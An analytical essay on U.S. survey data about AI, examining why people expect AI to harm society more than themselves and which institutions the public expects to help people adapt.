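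Daily users' expectations about relationships differed little from those of all adults. Some 53% of daily users expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 12% expected it to make them better, compared with 56% and 7% of all adults. Someone who uses AI to plan budgets has seen it help with problems and decisions, but that gives her no particular reason to think it will help people make friends.

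The Project Liberty Institute also describes the 4% who interact with AI "almost constantly" as more upbeat. This group is about 39 people, so any percentage for it has a margin of error of about 17 points.

A poll by the firm Morning Consult found much bigger differences. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day differed from all adults by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. Two-thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, compared with 34% of all adults. Forty-three percent of them would be more likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches or advertisements, compared with 17% of all adults. On regulating AI, they trusted the head of an AI company over their member of Congress by 44% to 34%, while the public preferred Congress by 34% to 26%.

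These results don't contradict the SSRS survey, because the poll's published questions are about trust, regulation, data centres and elections, not purpose or social bonds. Very heavy users are also a minority of users. If they were 30 points more favourable than the country and other weekly users matched the national figure, weekly users as a whole would be only about 8 points more favourable. The Washington AI Network, an AI policy forum, released the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

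None of these comparisons can show that using AI makes people hopeful, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. Young adults are an exception to any simple link between use and hope. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to affect society negatively, both the highest shares of any age group. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect a negative effect, though this group is also much more likely to be unsure.

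### The same people on themselves and on society

Pew's February 2026 survey removes two of the three differences by asking the same adults two questions about the next 20 years, one about AI's impact on society and one about its impact on "you, personally".

| Expected impact over 20 years | On society | On them personally |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 23% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
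| Negative | 40% | 31% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists about AI's effects on both society and people's own lives, but the gap was wider for society (24 points) than for their own lives (8 points). At least 9% of adults must have expected AI to harm society without expecting it to harm them.

Another recent poll found even more pessimism about AI's personal effects. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% expect the opposite, and 13% gave no opinion. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which may be why fewer of its respondents were pessimistic. People might also have different things in mind when asked about their daily lives, such as scam calls made with AI.

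The difference between personal and social expectations also appears outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. In four of them, more people expected generative AI to make their own lives better than worse. Pessimists about its effect on society significantly outnumbered optimists in three of the six, including the United States.

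Americans are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on workers in general than on their own jobs. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covers 1,533 Americans who had or wanted a job in June. Of those with jobs, 34% expected AI to improve their own job, 34% expected no effect, and 6% expected AI to replace it. Another 24% expected AI to make their job worse, half of them because it would become less fulfilling. But when all respondents had to choose between two statements about workplaces across the U.S. economy, 67% said AI will make workers' experience worse and 30% said it will improve it.

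The second question offered no neutral answer, which explains some of the difference. Counting only people who took a side, 53% were positive about their own job and 31% about the economy, so a difference of more than 20 points remains. The pessimistic statement about the economy also mentioned jobs being eliminated, so respondents who felt safe in their own jobs but expected others to lose theirs would have had good reason to choose it.

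News coverage can blur this distinction. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) takes its headline from the 67%, but that figure is about expectations for workers in general. Only 30% of employed people expected AI to replace or worsen their own job. The article also cites a spring survey by the Society for Human Resource Management of 5,875 workers on their current experience with AI. Of the 41% who used AI for work, 68% said it had made them more efficient and 63% said it had improved the quality of their work.

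### Thinking that other people are easier to harm

People may expect worse for society than for themselves partly because they underestimate other people. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for the tendency to think that the media influence others more than oneself. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026) traces it to egocentric and optimistic biases. In the related better-than-average effect, most people rate themselves above average at things they value, such as driving or honesty.

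If this explains the Elon results, we would expect people to think they handle AI better than others do, whether or not they do. In a national survey of 1,004 Americans, *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that respondents tended to believe they would benefit from ChatGPT more than others would. Respondents also thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently.

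Some of them could have been right, but the gap in perceived ability depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. If people were judging their advantage accurately, those who knew more should have seen a bigger gap. Confidence therefore seems to explain the answers better than skill does.

There is also evidence that AI makes people overconfident about their performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people using AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done. The research concerns people's judgments of their own scores, so it doesn't show that they underestimate others. It does suggest that some of the users who credited AI with better critical thinking overrated themselves.

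People may make exceptions for their friends as well. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants guessed on average that 42% of Americans use chatbots to write messages, and they thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were much less likely to. A woman who fears that AI will weaken human bonds may therefore be thinking of strangers who let ChatGPT write their birthday greetings, not her own sister. But participants also underestimated how many Americans do this, so they weren't simply assuming the worst about strangers.

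Chung and colleagues found that the more people rated their own ability to use ChatGPT above other people's, the less they supported government regulation of it, though they might be expected to want it restricted for everyone's sake. They were more likely to support programmes that teach people to use it well.

The third-person effect can't fully explain this contrast, because many people also report or expect problems of their own. Many users in the Elon survey felt lazy or too dependent on chatbots, and 31% in Pew's survey expect AI to be bad for them personally.

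### Judging life by experience and society by news

People know their own lives firsthand, but they learn about the rest of the country mostly from the media and from each other. An editor is more likely to run a story about a teenager who fell in love with a chatbot than one about a plumber who used one to write an invoice. If news coverage causes the pessimism about society, people who follow AI closely should be more pessimistic about society than others are, but differ less from them in how they see their own future.

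Reading about AI can change people's views of it, at least for a while. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on how people see it, but that reading a text warning of AI's dangers had a substantial effect. The experiment shows that a warning can make people more worried, but it does not measure how much of the public's worry comes from warnings.

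Pew's results don't fit the news explanation well. Of people who had heard or read a lot about AI, 39% expected it to have a negative effect on society, as did 41% of those who had heard a little. The groups differed more on how they expected AI to affect them personally, with 29% of the first group and 17% of the second expecting a positive effect. This isn't a clean test, because enthusiasts also read a lot about AI, and their optimism could hide an effect of bad news on everyone else.

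When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, so people also don't seem to be thinking mainly of films or disasters. In follow-up interviews for the SSRS survey with 18-to-29-year-olds, most participants saw benefits in AI for factual tasks, but several worried that it would make people impatient with each other or unwilling to learn through trial and error. People could develop these worries from watching their friends as well as from reading the news.

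Relying on the news can be reasonable. An accountant whose own job is safe may have no other way to find out that a firm across the country has stopped hiring graduates. She can judge her working day better from experience than from the news, but that experience is very poor evidence about the job market.

### When each person gains and the group loses

The explanations so far don't settle whether anyone is mistaken. Users could be right that AI helps them while the public is also right that it harms people in general, because a choice can help the person who makes it and slightly harm everyone else.

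Imagine an office of ten people. Whenever Priya has a question, she can ask a colleague or a bot. Using the bot is worth 60 minutes a week to her, after subtracting the enjoyment she loses by not asking a person. But when she asks colleagues, her questions give the other nine some company, and each of them would give up 10 minutes a week to keep it. The same is true of everyone else in the office. The table compares Priya's week with one in which nobody uses the bot, counting lost company as lost minutes.

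| How many of the other nine use the bot | If Priya asks colleagues | If Priya uses the bot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 60 minutes better |
| Four | 40 minutes worse | 20 minutes better |
| All nine | 90 minutes worse | 30 minutes worse |

In every row, Priya is 60 minutes better off with the bot. If all ten people use it for that reason, each saves 60 minutes but loses company worth 90, so everyone ends up 30 minutes worse off than if nobody had started. Priya can't fix this alone, because if she goes back to asking colleagues while they all use the bot, she will be 90 minutes worse off instead of 30.

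More generally, suppose each of n people gains b minutes from using the bot and costs every other person c minutes. Everyone loses if

(n − 1) × c > b

With a gain of 60 minutes and a loss of 10, that happens in any group of eight or more. In a group of six or fewer, everyone gains. The result also depends on how much people value the contact. If colleagues mostly find questions annoying, c is negative and the bot benefits everyone.

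If Elon surveyed this office, all ten people could truthfully say that the bot saves them time and that AI has weakened the bonds between them, and none of them would be biased or misinformed.

Something similar could happen with jobs. Suppose AI makes ten clerks 25% faster and the amount of work stays the same. The employer now needs only eight of them. Those eight may say AI has improved their work and still think it has been bad for clerks. The employer also keeps the wages of the other two. Many workers seem to expect something like this, since 51% of respondents in the Ipsos survey thought business owners and executives would be the only or main beneficiaries of AI at work, and 6% thought workers would be.

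There is some evidence for both assumptions in the office example. According to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers report saving time on 37% of tasks in which AI does part of the work and 53% of tasks in which it does most or all of it. There is less evidence of downsides for other people. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) is an interview study of people who use AI to guide how they communicate with others. Most described benefits to themselves, such as more confidence and peace of mind, but one said it sometimes felt as if her partner was "dating the AI".

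Another participant worried about losing what made them unique, because other people can use AI in the same way. This is a different kind of collective loss. The first person in a town to send a beautifully written job application stands out. That advantage disappears once everyone sends one, and employers can no longer tell from a letter who writes well.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues doesn't quite fit the office example. Priya would be worse off if only she gave up the bot, but the people who gave up AI in the trial became slightly less lonely. This suggests that some of the social harm falls on users without their noticing. If so, some satisfied users are wrong about how AI affects them, quite apart from any harm to others.

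### How much each difference matters

Pollsters have asked about relationships in several ways, which allows a rough estimate. The score in the table is the percentage who expect or report a good effect minus the percentage who expect or report a bad one.

| Who answered, and about what | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, on people's ability to form relationships as AI use grows | 7% | 56% | −49 |
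| Daily AI users, on the same question | 12% | 53% | −41 |
| Chatbot users, on their own relationships now | 13% | 15% | −2 |

The first two rows come from the SSRS survey and the third from Gottfried and colleagues. Asking daily users instead of all adults moves the score by only 8 points, while asking about people's own current relationships moves it by another 39.

Those 39 points combine the difference between oneself and society with the difference between now and later. In Pew's questions about AI's overall impact over 20 years, asking about people's own lives instead of society moved the score by 16 points. If the shift were the same for relationships, about 23 points would be left for the difference in time and everything else that changed between the surveys, including the wording. This crude estimate suggests that who answers matters least.

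The idea that the worried are mostly non-users therefore explains little of the puzzle. The third-person effect explains more, and research on ChatGPT supports it directly, but it can't account for people's worries about themselves. The effect of news is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Under the collective-loss explanation, both sets of answers could be true, though no survey has shown that people have collective loss in mind when they answer.

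The difference between people's current experience and their expectations for the future may matter more than any of these explanations. Of the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 61% said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it, while 72% said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships. A user can accurately report these effects in 2026 and still expect AI to change her friendships once it is more capable and more people rely on it.

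## Which institutions people expect to help

The office in the example would need a rule for everyone, or a manager who protected time for people to talk, because Priya couldn't solve the problem by giving up the bot on her own. Many experts in a canvass published in April also argued that individual effort would not be enough. In their follow-up survey, Rainie and Anderson asked all the adults surveyed how effective various institutions would be at helping people adapt to a world in which AI has more influence, and respondents ranked technology companies first.

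### What the center means by resilience

The canvass was about resilience, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center used to mean the qualities that help people "respond well to change, both good and bad". A clerk who loses her job to AI needs resilience in this sense, and so does one whose working week shrinks to two days on full pay and who has to decide how to spend the other five. The center listed eight dimensions of resilience, including emotional steadiness, a sense of self and purpose, the ability to tell fact from fiction, and readiness to change careers.

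All eight describe individuals. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's press release *New Report* (2026), Rainie was surprised that the experts insisted on starting at a higher level, because the center had written its questions with individuals in mind. The questions are therefore less likely to have produced that answer, although the essay prompt did ask how to reinforce "human and systems resilience".

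In the report by Anderson and Rainie, Marc Rotenberg, one of the experts and director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says he thinks individuals can't realistically find the errors in complex systems by themselves, so they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons. Suppose a lender's automated system refuses a man a mortgage. However level-headed he is, he can't tell whether it treats applicants from his neighbourhood unfairly, because he sees only his own refusal. A regulator could compare thousands of applications.

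The argument is weaker for a chatbot that someone chooses to use. In the programming experiment, people who used AI to understand the code seemed to lose nothing, so individual habits may matter a good deal there.

### What a canvass of experts can show

The center invited more than 4,000 experts, and the canvass ran from 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Anderson and Rainie report that 386 people answered at least one question and 251 wrote an answer in their own words. Each multiple-choice question drew about 330 to 360 answers. The main results were:

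- 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years.
- 56% expected that AI would then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.
- 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all.

These percentages have no margin of error because the respondents were not a random sample. The center already knew about half of the invited experts from earlier studies, and everyone invited could forward the link. People who worry about how AI affects human beings also had more reason to reply than those who see it as just another tool.

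The share among all invited experts could differ greatly from 82%. If 345 of 4,000 invited experts answered the first question and nobody forwarded the link, the 82% would be about 283 people. The share of invited experts who expect a much larger role for AI within ten years would then be only 7% if everyone who didn't answer disagreed with them, and 98% if everyone who didn't answer agreed. The true share is almost certainly much closer to 98% than to 7%, since the forecast is cautious, but the canvass can't establish that.

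The claim that institutions should come first has less numerical support than the forecast because none of the published multiple-choice questions covered it. Anderson and Rainie drew it from the essays, using LLMs to help identify the broad themes. They write that "most" of the experts considered individual grit insufficient, but don't give a count.

A canvass is better at collecting ideas than at measuring how many people hold them. The strength of Rotenberg's argument about regulators, for example, does not depend on how many other people made it.

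### What the experts proposed

Anderson and Rainie sort the proposals by who would have to act:

- Governments would agree on "red lines" for AI, require independent safety audits before a system's release, and give people a way to contest automated decisions. They would also change taxes to discourage employers from replacing workers.
- AI developers would build in pauses that make people think before they act, and would present answers as probable instead of certain.
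- Businesses would use AI to assist workers and would keep some areas of work free of it.
- Educators would teach "existential literacy", an understanding of how technology shapes people's goals, values and identities.
- Communities would invest in places where people meet, and set up citizen assemblies with a say in how AI is used locally.
- Individuals would talk their choices over with other people and spend more time away from screens.

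The list is unranked, and Anderson and Rainie don't say how many experts supported each item. Some proposals are much easier to test than others. Pauses resemble the way some AI tutors made students attempt a problem before getting an answer, and classes with such tutors did better in exams. "Existential literacy" is so broad that it would be hard to tell whether a school had taught it.

Some experts wanted rules because a company that added pauses, making its chatbot slower and more demanding, could lose customers to one that didn't. Requiring every company to add them would remove that risk, though users might still resent the delay.

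Not all the experts accepted this agenda. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, expects people to rise to the challenge because they have "such remarkable coping capabilities". Some contributors to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 10* also expect people to adapt whatever happens, though not always to their benefit. Thierer is right that people have adapted to new technology before, but they often had help from institutions such as public schools and unemployment insurance, so this history doesn't show that individuals can manage alone.

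Other experts disagreed about priorities. Doc Searls, an internet pioneer, wanted communities to guide their own relationship with AI, which would leave less to national governments. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued that preventing human extinction should come first because resilience can only help people if they survive.

### How the public rated each institution

Rainie and Anderson give these figures for all adults. The last column is 100% minus the other two columns, so it includes anyone who didn't answer.

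| Institution | Extremely or very effective | Somewhat effective | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies that make AI | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Colleges and universities | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| Employers | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Schools | 26% | 46% | 28% |

No institution got a majority in the first column. Rainie and Anderson describe the public's views as "generally hopeful", which is fair only if "somewhat effective" counts as hopeful. People might give that answer about an institution they expect to do a little good, or about one they have never thought of in connection with AI.

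Technology companies' 5-point lead over colleges is probably real, but it disappears when the "somewhat effective" answers are added, which puts technology companies at 77% and colleges at 78%. The same people rated both, so the margin of error on the 5-point difference depends on how their two answers were related. With a design effect of 1.4, it is about 4 points if the answers were unrelated, and less if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

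Rainie and Anderson write in their summary that confidence was "significantly lower" in the legal system, state and federal governments, and religious institutions, but they give no percentages for these. Lower confidence in governments and courts is awkward for the experts' agenda, because audits, red lines and a right to contest decisions would all depend on them. The experts and voters don't necessarily disagree, though, since experts who say governments must change and voters who expect little from them may both think governments are doing badly now.

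### Why the makers of AI came first

One likely reason people expect the most help from the companies whose products worry them is that these companies control the products. Unlike a school or church, a developer could change how its chatbot answers questions about medication for millions of people overnight.

The word "adapt" may also have favoured AI companies if people took it to mean learning to use AI, which those companies are obvious candidates to teach. Someone who thinks of adapting as paying the rent after losing a job to AI would more naturally look to the government. It isn't clear from the published question which kind of help people had in mind.

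Familiarity may matter too. Most adults use LLMs every week and probably get something useful from them. Far fewer have probably had a court or state agency help them with a problem caused by AI. If familiarity explains the result, users should rate technology companies higher than non-users do, but the summary doesn't separate the two groups' answers.

Another possibility is that respondents were rating what institutions are able to do, not what they expect them to do. Rainie and Anderson sometimes write that institutions "could be" effective and sometimes that they are "likely to be". A cigarette company, for example, could do a great deal to reduce smoking by making its cigarettes less addictive, but few people would expect it to. If respondents had ability in mind, the 39% is weak evidence of what they think technology companies will actually do.

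### Being effective and being trusted

People judge AI companies much more harshly when asked about their character and conduct. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that in July, 23% of people in battleground congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably. In the same survey, 65% agreed that AI chief executives are part of a "corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products, while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The districts don't represent the whole country. The favourability figures are better evidence than the responses to the "corrupt elite" statement, which combines several accusations.

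*Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies aren't doing enough to prevent harm from AI. In May, 77% had expected such companies to be at least somewhat effective in helping people adapt. If opinions changed little in between, at least about half of adults must hold both views. The two are compatible, since a person can think a company is able to help but is neglecting to.

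People also don't seem to want AI companies to write their own rules. Over 90% of Americans think it is very or somewhat important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In the Morning Consult poll, more adults trusted their member of Congress than the head of an AI company to regulate AI. The order was reversed in the Elon survey, where technology companies came well ahead of the federal government. The most likely reason is that the Elon question was about helping people, while the Morning Consult question was about controlling companies.

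But that preference for Congress is weak, since 40% of adults chose neither. Navigator Research reports that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. Some may suspect that the companies have already won over the politicians. In a national survey in April, 34% named technology and AI companies when asked to choose up to three industries with too much influence over U.S. politics. The most common answer was oil and gas companies, at 40%.

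### What workers expect if AI affects their jobs

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's October survey on work, only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs, and 58% had little or no confidence. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 39% for technology companies in May, because the October question covered only workers and concerned their own jobs rather than adaptation in general. Still, it is consistent with the low ratings for governments in the May survey.

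People also rated every local institution on the list as more unprepared than prepared for changes in the job market. Employers seem to be falling short of even modest expectations. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (Reese, 2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, which found that employers weren't preparing workers with training or guidance. In the October survey, 52% said that guidance on AI's limits, and on when human judgment should take priority, would be extremely or very helpful.

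The October survey also found that 60% of adults agreed that workers must adapt on their own and not expect outside help. People could agree because they believe workers should be self-reliant, or because they want help but are sure none is coming, so the result doesn't show that the public rejects the experts' view that institutions should lead. The survey also found that 59% agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, so at least 19% of adults agreed with both statements.

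### What a policymaker could infer

A new state agency to help people adapt to AI would probably start with little public confidence. Colleges seem like a better place to offer courses, since 78% of adults expect colleges to be at least somewhat effective, and colleges don't share AI companies' commercial interest in increasing AI use.

People who expect little help from a government agency may want a better agency, and the demand for guardrails suggests that many want the government to do more. The results therefore don't show that the public wants government to stay out. The 39% doesn't justify leaving regulation to technology companies either, because nobody asked those respondents whether the companies should regulate themselves.

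The ratings also don't measure how well programmes work. People may underrate a good job centre they have never visited, or overrate a college that teaches outdated software. To test a retraining course, the governor could offer places by lottery and, a year later, compare the pay and sense of purpose of applicants who got a place with those of applicants who didn't.
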